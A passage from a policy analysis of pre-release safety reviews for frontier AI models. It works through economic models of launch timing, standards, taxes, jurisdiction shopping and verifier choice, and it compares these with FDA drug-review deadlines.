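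The draws also leave out uncertainty about the cost of delay, which the panel didn't estimate. There were no public data on this cost that the paper couldN use, and its value comes from the range in which the developer faces a real choice. For the step to Mythos Preview, some head start remained best at every cost tested, but it got shorter as the cost rose. Based on the OpenRouter figures, holding back a finished model for 24 weeks would cost 38 to 82 percent of its lifetime revenue, less whatever the early users paid. The simulated developer also counts defenders' losses as its own and has no competitors. A real developer might choose a much shorter head start, and a rival could end it at any time by releasing a similar model.

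*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) examines when delaying a public release gives defenders a useful head start. The head start works only if defenders have their protection in place before the release and before attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere. In one example, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers need three months to obtain a model. The head start then succeeds only about 11 percent of the time, whether it lasts one year or has no limit.

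Commey also compares a head start followed by publication of the model's weights with three alternatives: permanent restricted access, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. The head start was best for 31 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and immediate publication with safeguards was best for 44 percent. These shares aren't directly comparable with those in *The Oracle's Gambit*, because Commey considers different options and gives weight to the wider benefits of open models. They also aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Widening those ranges raised the share for permanent restricted access from 18 to 32 percent.

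Defenders also need a reason to use the time. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models a bank that searches its own software for weaknesses before an attacker can find them. The bank works harder if it must pay for more of the damage from a breach. But an attacker that expects repairs will also search faster, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start reduces this problem because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker has access to the AI. It therefore justifies liability at least as high as a shorter head start would.

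The waits now under discussion in Washington are short for this purpose. In Commey's main example, defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place, and attackers take about a year to find a substitute. By Commey's formula, a 21-day head start would succeed 13 percent of the time, a 30-day one 18 percent, and a one-year one 70 percent. Even the lower figures may be optimistic, because the formula allows some defenders to finish almost immediately. According to industry data in *The Oracle's Gambit*, software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw, three times the wait in Warner's bill.

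## When does a review that can refuse a model lengthen testing?

A review that can refuse a model lengthens testing if its standard is well above what developers would otherwise launch. Developers will also do more of that testing before they submit the model if a refusal is worse for them than finishing the work first. Lenient standards and quick, cheap reviews have weaker effects, and some lenient standards are worse than having none.

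### How a minimum standard changes the race

In Qi's example, quality depends only on development time, so a minimum standard sets an earliest launch date. Without a standard, the first developer launches at 0.38 and the second at 2.40. A standard that developers can first meet at 0.50 delays the first launch to 0.50. The second developer still launches at 2.40 because it earns more by improving its model than by launching earlier.

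A tougher standard can make both developers launch on the same day. If one developer launches on the first permitted day, the other can launch with it and get half the market, or wait until t = 2.40 and get 30 percent. Waiting is worth 0.215. Launching together at time t is worth half of e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)), which is 0.187 at t = 0.50 and reaches 0.215 at about t = 0.61. If developers can't meet the standard before t = 0.61, both launch on the day they meet it, so a cluster of launches may come from the rule itself.

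The table shows the outcome for several standards, including Qi's measure of net value to society (value to customers minus harm).

| Standard first met at | Launch dates | Quality at launch | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.32 and 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 and 2.40 | 0.39 and 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 and 2.40 | 0.45 and 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | Both at 0.65 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
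| 1.00 | Both at 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 2.40 | Both at 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 2.64 | Both at 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 4.00 | Both at 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

The table shows that society does worse with a standard than without one if developers first meet it between about 0.61 and 0.74, because the first model improves a little and the second gets much worse. Qi claims that every standard up to the best one, at 2.64, improves on having no rule. Qi misses the exception by assuming that both developers would launch at 0.38 without a rule.

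A standard that is too strict harms society much less here than one that is too lenient. This result depends on Qi's assumptions that waiting reduces value by only 10 percent per unit of time and that better models are safer. An overly strict standard does more harm if models go out of date quickly.

Unlike a freeze, a standard also lets a developer that gets a bad result keep working until the model passes.

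### What a refusal costs

A developer is rarely sure that its model will pass. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of passing if the developer files it now and an 80 percent chance after another week of tests. If the reviewer refuses it, the developer fixes the fault and passes at the second attempt, so a refusal delays the launch by the length of one more review. The extra week of tests avoids a second review one time in ten, so on average it brings the launch forward only if a review takes more than ten weeks.

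The ten-week figure applies if repairing a refused model takes no time. If the developer would have to do the extra week of work anyway after a refusal, that week is wasted only in the 70 percent of cases where the model would have passed without it. The extra week is then worthwhile if a review takes more than seven weeks. Bad publicity after a refusal would lower this threshold further.

By the simpler calculation, the extra week of testing is worthwhile when reviews take three to six months, the usual estimate for China. With a 30-day review, it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of passing by at least 23 percentage points. A government that speeds up its reviews therefore gives developers less reason to test before they file.

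### Trial filings

A developer that isn't sure what the reviewer wants can find out by filing. Suppose it knows only that its model needs between zero and 20 more weeks of work, with every length equally likely. A refusal would reveal exactly what is missing, and the developer would then do that work and file again.

After w weeks of work, there is a w/20 chance that the model is already good enough and another week would be wasted. There is a 1/20 chance that the next week makes the difference and saves a whole review. The expected gain and loss are equal when w is the length of a review in weeks. A developer therefore files after 13 weeks if reviews take 13 weeks, with a 65 percent chance of passing, and after one week if they take one week, with a 5 percent chance. A developer that can keep working during the review loses even less by filing early.

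If the reviewer makes no mistakes, trial filings don't make launched models less safe, because a refused developer still has to do the missing work. But they take up the reviewer's time and may delay other applicants. A clearer standard would remove much of the reason for trial filings, since a developer that knows what it must achieve can file once it has done so. An authority could also discourage them by charging a fee, requiring a gap before a second filing or publishing refusals. China doesn't publish refusals, so a failed attempt there takes time but does little harm to the developer's reputation.

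### Which products reach the reviewer

A reviewer usually knows less about a product than the company that files it. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that has private information about its product and can run up to two tests before filing. Everyone sees the test results. Testing and filing both cost money, and the regulator can only approve or refuse.

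Suppose the company privately expects its model's quality to be either 0.30 or 0.20, and the regulator requires at least 0.32. For one choice of numbers in the paper's formulas, a successful test raises the higher estimate to 0.36, which is enough for approval. The same result raises the lower estimate only to 0.27, so the weaker model needs a second success, which brings it to 0.33.

A regulator that sees one success can't tell which kind of product it is reviewing. If the two kinds are equally common and both companies file after one success, the average quality of the filed products is 0.327. The regulator then does best to approve them all, although 40 percent are below its standard. If only 40 percent of products are of the better kind, the average falls to 0.318, and the regulator refuses all the filed products, including the good ones.

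Carpenter and Ting find that companies with the best private information and early results tend to file first. The rest either run more tests or give up. The threat of refusal deters companies from submitting the worst products, but the regulator can't screen out those just below its standard. The average quality of approved products is often exactly the minimum the regulator will accept.

The cost of testing also affects how much a regulator should trust a filing. A company that finds tests expensive is tempted to skip them, so its filing is suspicious if it comes quickly and more convincing if it follows a long series of tests. A company that finds tests cheap is more believable when it files quickly, since the regulator may suspect that a late filing followed poor early results. Regulators are most likely to approve bad products when they trust the filing, which happens with quick filings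 from large companies, for whom tests are cheaper, and late filings from small ones. Carpenter and Ting found support for this pattern in US drug approvals.

Frontier developers don't clearly belong to either group. They can easily afford the tests, but each week of delay may cost them a large part of a model's revenue. A reviewer who looked only at their budgets might trust a quick filing too much.

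Filing fees have a similar drawback. A company that pays a high fee shows confidence in its product, so the regulator approves more readily. A fee can therefore discourage trial filings and still let more bad products through.

### Why approval may not be enough

A regulator that refuses harmful models can still end up with models riskier than they should be. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes that a developer chooses how novel its technology is, and that greater novelty makes the harm to others more uncertain. Under these assumptions, the developer chooses too much novelty even when the regulator controls every release.

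Suppose one design would give customers 100 in benefits and cause 60 in harm to others, while a bolder design would give 105 and cause 95. Both do more good than harm, so the regulator would approve either. A developer that captures the benefits and ignores the harm builds the bolder one, and society gains 10 instead of 40. The 2023 paper finds that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap.

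The version that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) published under the same title leaves out the choice of novelty and studies disagreement about risk. In it, a single developer can try its model on a limited number of users, then release it to everyone or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

Making the developer pay for harm doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model earns 100, the regulator expects it to do 150 of harm, and the developer expects 50. If the developer pays only for harm that actually occurs, it expects a profit of 50 and launches. A tax of 150 at launch would stop it, because the developer would owe more than the model earns, however little harm it expects.

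A launch tax can't also make every developer choose the right size of trial. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it overvalues the trial and wants too many users in it. In one version of the paper's formula, the number of users rises with the square of the ratio of the trial's value to its cost. A developer whose estimate of this ratio is twice the regulator's would want four times as many users. The regulator could correct for this if it knew each developer's beliefs, but a developer would exaggerate its worries to pay less.

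Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy instead. If the risk is low, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of users in a trial and, after seeing the results, approves a full release or orders a withdrawal. The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, because every developer wants at least that many users and so chooses exactly the limit. If a release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes its model's weights, the best policy is a single decision to allow or forbid it.

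This policy adds testing after the model reaches its first users and before it reaches the public. The 2026 paper gives Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release that produces information about risk. Trusted organisations may find faults in a model during such a release, but they can't show what criminals would do with it.

The result also depends on whose beliefs are right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so their analysis doesn't count the loss when an overly pessimistic regulator blocks a good model. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators and the two disagree little.

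### What a safety tax does to a race

In Qi's model, developers and the regulator agree about the harm, which makes a tax more effective. Each developer pays a tax at launch that is higher for a worse AI model and rises with the developer's market share. The tax moves the first launch from 0.38 to 0.78. Qi again assumes that both developers launch together, but by the same formulas the second would do better to wait until about 2.54.

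The tax raises net value to society from 0.06 to 0.41. A standard does better only if developers can't meet it before a date of about 1.1. Even with the tax, the first launch is still far earlier than the best date of 2.64, because the tax makes a poor model less profitable without reducing the leader's market share. Qi recommends combining the tax with a standard, which would stop developers from gaining that share by launching too early.

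Here too, a payment for actual harm has less effect when developers are optimistic. If both expect half as much harm as the regulator does, the first launch comes at 0.63 instead of 0.78.

### When weak rules lower safety

For many AI products, a general-purpose developer trains a model and a specialist company adapts it for a use such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a rule sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. Each company pays for its own improvements, and the two share the revenue.

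In the main example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Adding safety costs a company the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.50. The general-purpose developer receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a net gain of 0.1875.

Suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40, which it already exceeds. If the general-purpose developer invests nothing in safety, the specialist has to add the full 0.40. The developer then receives 0.20, which is better than 0.1875, so it stops investing in safety and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect.

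Laufer and colleagues prove that, in every version of their model with this type of cost, some minimum on the specialist backfires if both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. Rules that apply only to the general-purpose developer don't backfire, and rules for both companies can make both better off. In the example, if the first company must reach 0.50 and the final product must reach 1.00, safety doubles and each company's net gain from it rises to 0.25. Each can invest more because it knows that the other must also contribute.

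China's review applies to services for the public, so it could create this problem where a service runs on another company's AI model. The main US proposals cover frontier developers, and the theoretical model predicts that reviewing them would not backfire. That prediction assumes that the specialist builds on the safety it receives, but adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Some dangers, such as strong hacking ability, may also be hard for a specialist to remove. The theoretical model doesn't include launch dates or competing developers, so it can predict who will do the safety work but not how long they will spend on it.

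### When the test is unreliable

Critics of pass-or-fail review object that nobody can yet write a standard that measures AI safety well. Qi partly agrees, noting that Europe's standards bodies have repeatedly delayed the technical standards for the AI Act. A poor test affects each of the results above differently.

Minimum standards are risky if the test overstates quality. In Qi's example, a standard meant to produce a testing time of 1.00 requires a quality of 0.63. If the test overstates quality by 0.15, developers can pass after a testing time of about 0.66, and society is worse off than with no standard. In the supply-chain example, the same error reduces the effective minimum from 0.60, which would have raised safety, to 0.45, which lowers it. An authority that doubts its test therefore has a reason to set the standard higher than it otherwise would.

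Errors in measuring harm weaken a tax more gradually than a pass-or-fail test, because the amount of tax changes with the measured harm, while a small error in the test can decide whether a developer may launch. If the regulator detects only half of the harm, the first launch under the tax comes at 0.63, and net value to society falls from 0.41 to 0.31, still well above the 0.06 without a tax.

Random errors by the reviewer weaken the reason to test before filing. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 20 percent of sound models and wrongly passes 20 percent of unsound ones. A week of testing that raises the chance of having a sound model by 10 percentage points then raises the chance of passing by only 6. In the simpler calculation, that week is worthwhile only if a review takes at least about 17 weeks, rather than ten.

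Errors also make trial filings dangerous. If an unsound model has a 10 percent chance of passing each time, and the errors are independent, a developer that files it ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting it approved. The reviewer can reduce this risk by taking earlier refusals into account. It is also more important, when reviews make errors, that a developer loses something by filing again.

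A developer may also work on whatever the test measures and neglect everything else. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) studies a similar problem in government. An agency writes regulations, and an overseer that sees only some of the agency's work can veto them. The agency does too much of the work that the overseer can see and too little of the rest, but the veto can still improve the regulations overall. By analogy, an AI review with incomplete tests could still make models safer, though it would do least about dangers that the tests don't cover. Reviewers could limit this neglect by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

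The two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues works better under uncertainty because the regulator doesn't have to set a numerical standard in advance. The trial in the 2026 paper reduces but doesn't remove the uncertainty, and the regulator decides on the evidence available. But the paper assumes that the results are public and that the developer can't influence them. A developer that chose the trial users, or reported only the favourable results, could win approval for a model that the regulator would otherwise have withdrawn.

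## When do developers seek out lenient jurisdictions?

A strict review lengthens testing only if developers go through it. A developer has reason to avoid the review when complying would cost it more revenue than it earns in the market that requires the review.

People use "jurisdiction shopping" for at least five moves. In a staggered launch, a developer first releases a model in countries that allow it immediately, then enters the strict market after the review there. Withdrawal means never selling the model in the strict market. Relocation means moving the company, or the work that a rule covers, to another country. Where private firms carry out reviews, a developer can stay where it is and hire a lenient reviewer. A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it, which avoids any review triggered by a launch. A staggered launch makes customers in the strict market wait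 but still takes the model through the review there, while the other moves can avoid that review.

### A model with six months to sell

Suppose a model will earn 1 unit of revenue a month worldwide for six months, until a better one replaces it. A quarter of that revenue comes from a market with a three-month review. If the developer launches everywhere else first, it loses three months of sales in the strict market, or 0.75 units. Withdrawing from that market would cost 1.5 units, so the developer staggers the launch and goes through the review.

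Now suppose the strict market bars any model that the developer has already released elsewhere. Delaying the release everywhere for three months would cost 3. Withdrawing from the strict market still costs only 1.5, so the developer withdraws, and the strict market loses both the model and any influence over it. The developer would stay if the review took less than 1.5 months.

In general, the developer will accept a worldwide wait if the wait is shorter than the model's life multiplied by the strict market's share of revenue. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

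| Case | Cost of waiting everywhere | Cost of withdrawing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 1.5 | Withdraws |
| Review takes one month | 1 | 1.5 | Waits |
| Model sells for 18 months | 3 | 4.5 | Waits |
| Strict market provides 60% of revenue | 3 | 3.6 | Waits |
| Strict market provides 3% of revenue | 3 | 0.18 | Withdraws |

With a three-month review, a developer switches from the lenient jurisdiction to the strict one once the model's life exceeds 12 months or the strict market provides more than half of the revenue.

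Real models lose revenue gradually. Based on the OpenRouter estimates, a jurisdiction that provides a quarter of a developer's revenue could probably require it to delay a launch worldwide by 30 days, but would probably lose the developer if it required 90.

A staggered launch protects customers in the strict market from faults such as false answers, and it lets reviewers learn from some months of use elsewhere. It protects much less against hacking, because once the model launches abroad, criminals there can use it to attack computers in the strict market.

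### Rules on products and rules on companies

*EADC* (2026), a test of how well language models comply with AI laws, points out that the EU's AI Act applies to AI that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company is established. A developer that moved its headquarters from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply unless it also gave up its European customers. A rule that covers only companies established in a country is easier to escape, because a company can move away and keep all its customers. If such a rule imposed a three-month wait on every launch, moving would spare the developer that wait on each later model.

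*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules, cites a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The warning applies mainly to rules on companies. To leave, a frontier developer would have to move researchers and find new data centres, so a short review alone is unlikely to drive it away.

Rules on companies can apply across more countries than rules on sales. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release. The government cited a claimed jailbreak. A European rule on sales could have protected customers in Europe but could not have stopped Anthropic from serving the rest of the world.

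Publishing a model's weights weakens both kinds of rule. Anyone can download the files and run the model in the strict market, where there may be no seller to fine, and punishing the developer at home doesn't remove the copies already downloaded. Commey cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change it. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened access through its own servers that day and published the weights eleven days later. A foreign authority that first heard of the model on 16 July and needed 21 days to examine it would have finished ten days after the weights were published.

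Governments can still regulate companies that host an open model for paying customers. Licences also have some effect. Meta's licence for its Llama models that handle both images and text gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but this deters businesses more than criminals. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's code of practice encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, because monitoring misuse afterwards is difficult.

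### Which laws have delayed launches?

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, compared with their US releases, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the models in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26 percent in the EU. The EU had to wait for the highest-ranked model of the time only once, in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late. Software developers in Europe could use the model from the start.

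GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the study's data ended. The study therefore can't show how developers behave when a safety regulator can fine them or restrict a model.

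The UK's data protection law is much like the EU's, yet the UK had fewer delayed launches. GovAI suggests that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, a regulator could reduce delays by giving guidance sooner, without lowering its standards.

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is a typical case involving privacy law. Meta halted its European launch in June 2024 after discussions with Ireland's data protection regulator, which welcomed the company's decision to pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to Tech Monitor, Meta argued that the assistant needed such material to reflect Europe's languages and cultures. In July 2024, Meta also said it would withhold its multimodal models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. BTW Media's *Meta pauses EU AI model rollout amid regulatory concerns*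 links that decision to the same privacy law.

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU or the UK, where it was still unavailable on 20 January 2025. Fortune (2025) blamed European regulation in general terms, which is weaker evidence that regulation caused the delay than a dispute over a specific rule would be.

Apple's delays involve competition law. Apple Intelligence launched in the US in October 2024 but reached European iPhones only in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the link between the Act and the delay unclear and asked whether Apple had strategic reasons.

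On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the Digital Markets Act would force it to give rival assistants access to private data without adequate protection. It had offered to launch Siri AI while opening the system to rivals over 18 months. The European Commission replies in *EU Citizens Q&A* that nothing in the Act prohibits the launch and that Apple had in effect asked for an exemption of 18 months or more. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides held talks on 30 June, with Siri AI still unavailable on European iPhones.

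Apple did plan to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. The Commission has designated Apple's iPhone and iPad systems under the Act but not its Mac system, so the Mac plan supports Apple's claim that the Act made the difference. It doesn't show that Apple couldn't comply. Withholding a popular product also puts pressure on the regulator, so Apple's stated reason may be partly a bargaining position.

These European cases show that large companies will stagger or withhold launches when a law threatens their data or their control of a platform, but none of them involved a safety review. Better tests would not have settled whether Meta could train on people's posts or whether Apple had to open its system to competitors. Companies could plan more easily around a review that ends in a clear approval.

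### When regulators compete

A government that wants AI companies to build or launch in its country may shorten its review, and a neighbour that loses launches may then shorten its own. The temptation is strongest when companies can move easily and most of the harm falls abroad. Suppose hosting a launch brings a country benefits worth 10, and the model is expected to do damage worth 30, spread evenly over ten countries including the host. The host gains 7 after subtracting its share of the damage, while the ten countries together have a net loss of 20.

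Standards can also spread from a strict market to lenient ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It happens when a market is too large to give up, its rule applies to any product sold there, and a single product for all countries is cheaper than separate versions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites earlier research in which competition between regulators increased regulation.

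For AI models, this process should spread testing to other countries more easily than it spreads launch delays. A developer that has tested a model and trained it to refuse dangerous requests for one market has little reason to sell a version without that training elsewhere. But it can easily launch on different dates in different countries, so a waiting period may delay sales only where the law requires it.

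States can copy another state's rule even when companies don't adopt it themselves, as New York and Illinois did with California's. Copying can also weaken a proposal. New York, for example, dropped its proposed ban on unreasonably risky releases when it copied California's rule.

EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to delay several deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to Wharton's *EU AI Act Update*. Late technical standards had made the original dates hard to meet, so the delay is not clear evidence of a retreat under competitive pressure. The delayed deadlines apply to AI in uses such as hiring. Frontier developers have separate duties, which are already in force.

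A small country has less power to set terms for developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that overly strict British rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. It recommends that the UK align its rules with international commitments and the EU's requirements. Countries that acted together would have the market share that each lacks alone.

### One federal rule or stricter states?

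American states face the same problem inside one national market. If one state required a 30-day wait and another required 60, a developer would have to hold back its model nationwide for 60 days, launch state by state, or leave the stricter state. Customers could easily get around a state-by-state launch. A state also can't run classified tests alone. A single federal rule would give developers one filing date and no more lenient state to choose.

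Charlie Bullock of LawAI accepts much of this case. Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025) argues that frontier AI is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that the federal government should ideally be its main regulator. Bullock also takes seriously the concern that early state rules could harm innovation and be hard to undo, but finds that the state laws in force do not significantly burden developers.

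The case for letting states go further is strongest when Congress would block their laws without setting federal rules in their place. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have blocked nearly all state regulation aimed at AI. States can also try different rules before Congress settles on one, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as "laboratories of democracy" for AI legislation.

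Bullock wants Congress to override only the kinds of state law it replaces, and to adjust the division of power over the years. Electricity regulation developed this way. Cities regulated first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales but left retail sales to the states. In the narrowest version of this approach, a federal reporting duty would replace California's but wouldn't stop a state from adding a waiting period. Developers would object that one state's waiting period could delay a national launch. Supporters would answer that a weak federal rule shouldn't prevent a state from protecting its residents.

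### Who chooses the reviewer?

Countries could shorten the total wait through mutual recognition, which means accepting each other's reviews. If two markets each took three months and reviewed models one after the other, a developer would wait six months for full access. Mutual recognition would cut this to three. But if one country's review took three months and the other's took one month, every developer would file with the faster authority. A faster review isn't necessarily weaker, but the stricter country would lose control over quality unless both applied the same standard. The countries could instead share test results and each make its own decision.

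In the EU, makers of riskier medical devices can choose who reviews them. They need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to inspect devices. The maker pays the notified body it chooses, and a certificate from any of them is valid throughout the EU.

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality controls. The company had deceived its auditors, so the scandal is better evidence of weak inspection than of shopping for a lenient inspector. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes a more direct test, in which undercover reporters offered notified bodies an invented hip implant with serious defects and found some willing to help it get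 approved. The EU's 2017 device regulation bars makers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to declare earlier refusals.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides stronger evidence. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' choice of auditor.

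*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark, 2020) argues for private reviewers because governments move more slowly than AI advances and have little money to develop new methods of regulation. Governments could set the goals while licensed private regulators compete to regulate better. The FRONTIER Act has a similar design, requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

The small number of frontier developers makes this design risky. Suppose a verifier has two equally valuable clients, and one deserves a bad report. If the verifier writes it, the client leaves and the verifier loses half its income. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all its income. Staying silent is therefore more profitable unless the chance of discovery exceeds 50 percent. With ten equally valuable clients, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Anthropic's draft bill would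 remove the deterrent of losing a licence, because its evaluators would not need one.

The government could assign verifiers or pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. Alternatively, it could let developers choose their verifiers, but repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself and require developers to disclose why they replaced a verifier. Either approach would let several firms develop new methods.

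### Using a model without launching it

While customers wait for a model, its developer can use it to write code and run experiments. The developer could also do this after launch, so internal use reduces the cost of waiting only if it uses computing power that would otherwise have served customers. In the worked example, a worldwide wait of three months costs 3 in lost sales. If using the spare computing power for its own research gained the developer 0.5 a month, the wait would cost a net 1.5, the same as withdrawing from the strict market. With a larger monthly gain, the developer would accept the review and keep using the unreviewed model in the meantime.

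A launch review does little about an AI system that misbehaves inside the company or speeds up work on a more dangerous successor. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use. Because developers change their models constantly, such a rule would have to define when a new version needs another review. For example, it could require one when a model first gains access to the company's own code and computers.

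Limited releases fall between internal use and a public launch. GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that reached the EU or UK late, but it did find several models that companies gave only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber. A review that begins only when the general public gets access would miss these releases, even if thousands of employees at the selected organisations were using the model.

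## What have review deadlines and delays done in medicine and science?

For decades, companies have needed a regulator's approval before selling some medical products, and scientists in some fields race fiercely with no regulator overseeing them. Researchers have studied both settings to learn whether hurried reviewers miss dangers and whether a close rival makes people finish sooner and do worse work. They couldn't assign real reviews or races at random, so most of their results leave some doubt about cause and effect.

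### Deadlines for the reviewer

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year, drug companies agreed with Congress to pay fees in return for faster decisions. The agency hired more staff and promised to finish 90% of reviews on time. Priority drugs, which offer a major improvement over existing treatments, had a six-month deadline. The deadline for other drugs was 12 months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

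The law set no penalty for an individual late decision, but the agency risked losing fee income if it missed its targets. A deadline tied to funding could change how well reviewers work. Most models of launch timing leave out this effect and treat a review as taking the time set by the rule and finding the problems it is meant to find.

Deadlines certainly changed when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. The table gives the chance of approval in a given month of the review as a multiple of the chance at the same stage before deadlines existed.

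| Type of review | Two months before the deadline month | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, six-month deadline | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, ten-month deadline | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline for standard drugs from 12 months to ten, the peak in approvals moved too, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak. The pattern is imperfect, though, because priority drugs were still 11 times as likely as before to win approval in the month after the deadline, and the drop after the ten-month deadline could be due to chance.

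There is much more dispute about whether the hurried approvals were less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) first reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A problem was severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The FDA could not reproduce the numbers and sent the journal a detailed objection, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

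Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but replied that the agency's records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent had a severe problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the rates substantially. If four of the 13 were counted by mistake, the first group's rate would fall from 15 to 10 percent.

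The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs counted as approved near a deadline. According to Fierce Pharma, an FDA official told an industry conference that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the corrected study, only 28 percent of drugs were in that group.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the company's experience, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and whether the drug had priority review. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. Withdrawals are rare, and the reported margin of error for the withdrawal figure runs from about 1.5 to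 32 times the odds.

A drug that raises doubts takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. It could cause problems later even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching similar drugs, and by comparing the pre-deadline approvals with drugs the FDA approved at the same stage before it had deadlines. Both checks supported the original result. But they could match only on what they could measure, and their data left out drugs that the FDA refused.

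In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question using more controls and what they considered clean data. They found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already written to the journal about the 2008 study, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but the evidence that they let more dangerous drugs through is suggestive at best.

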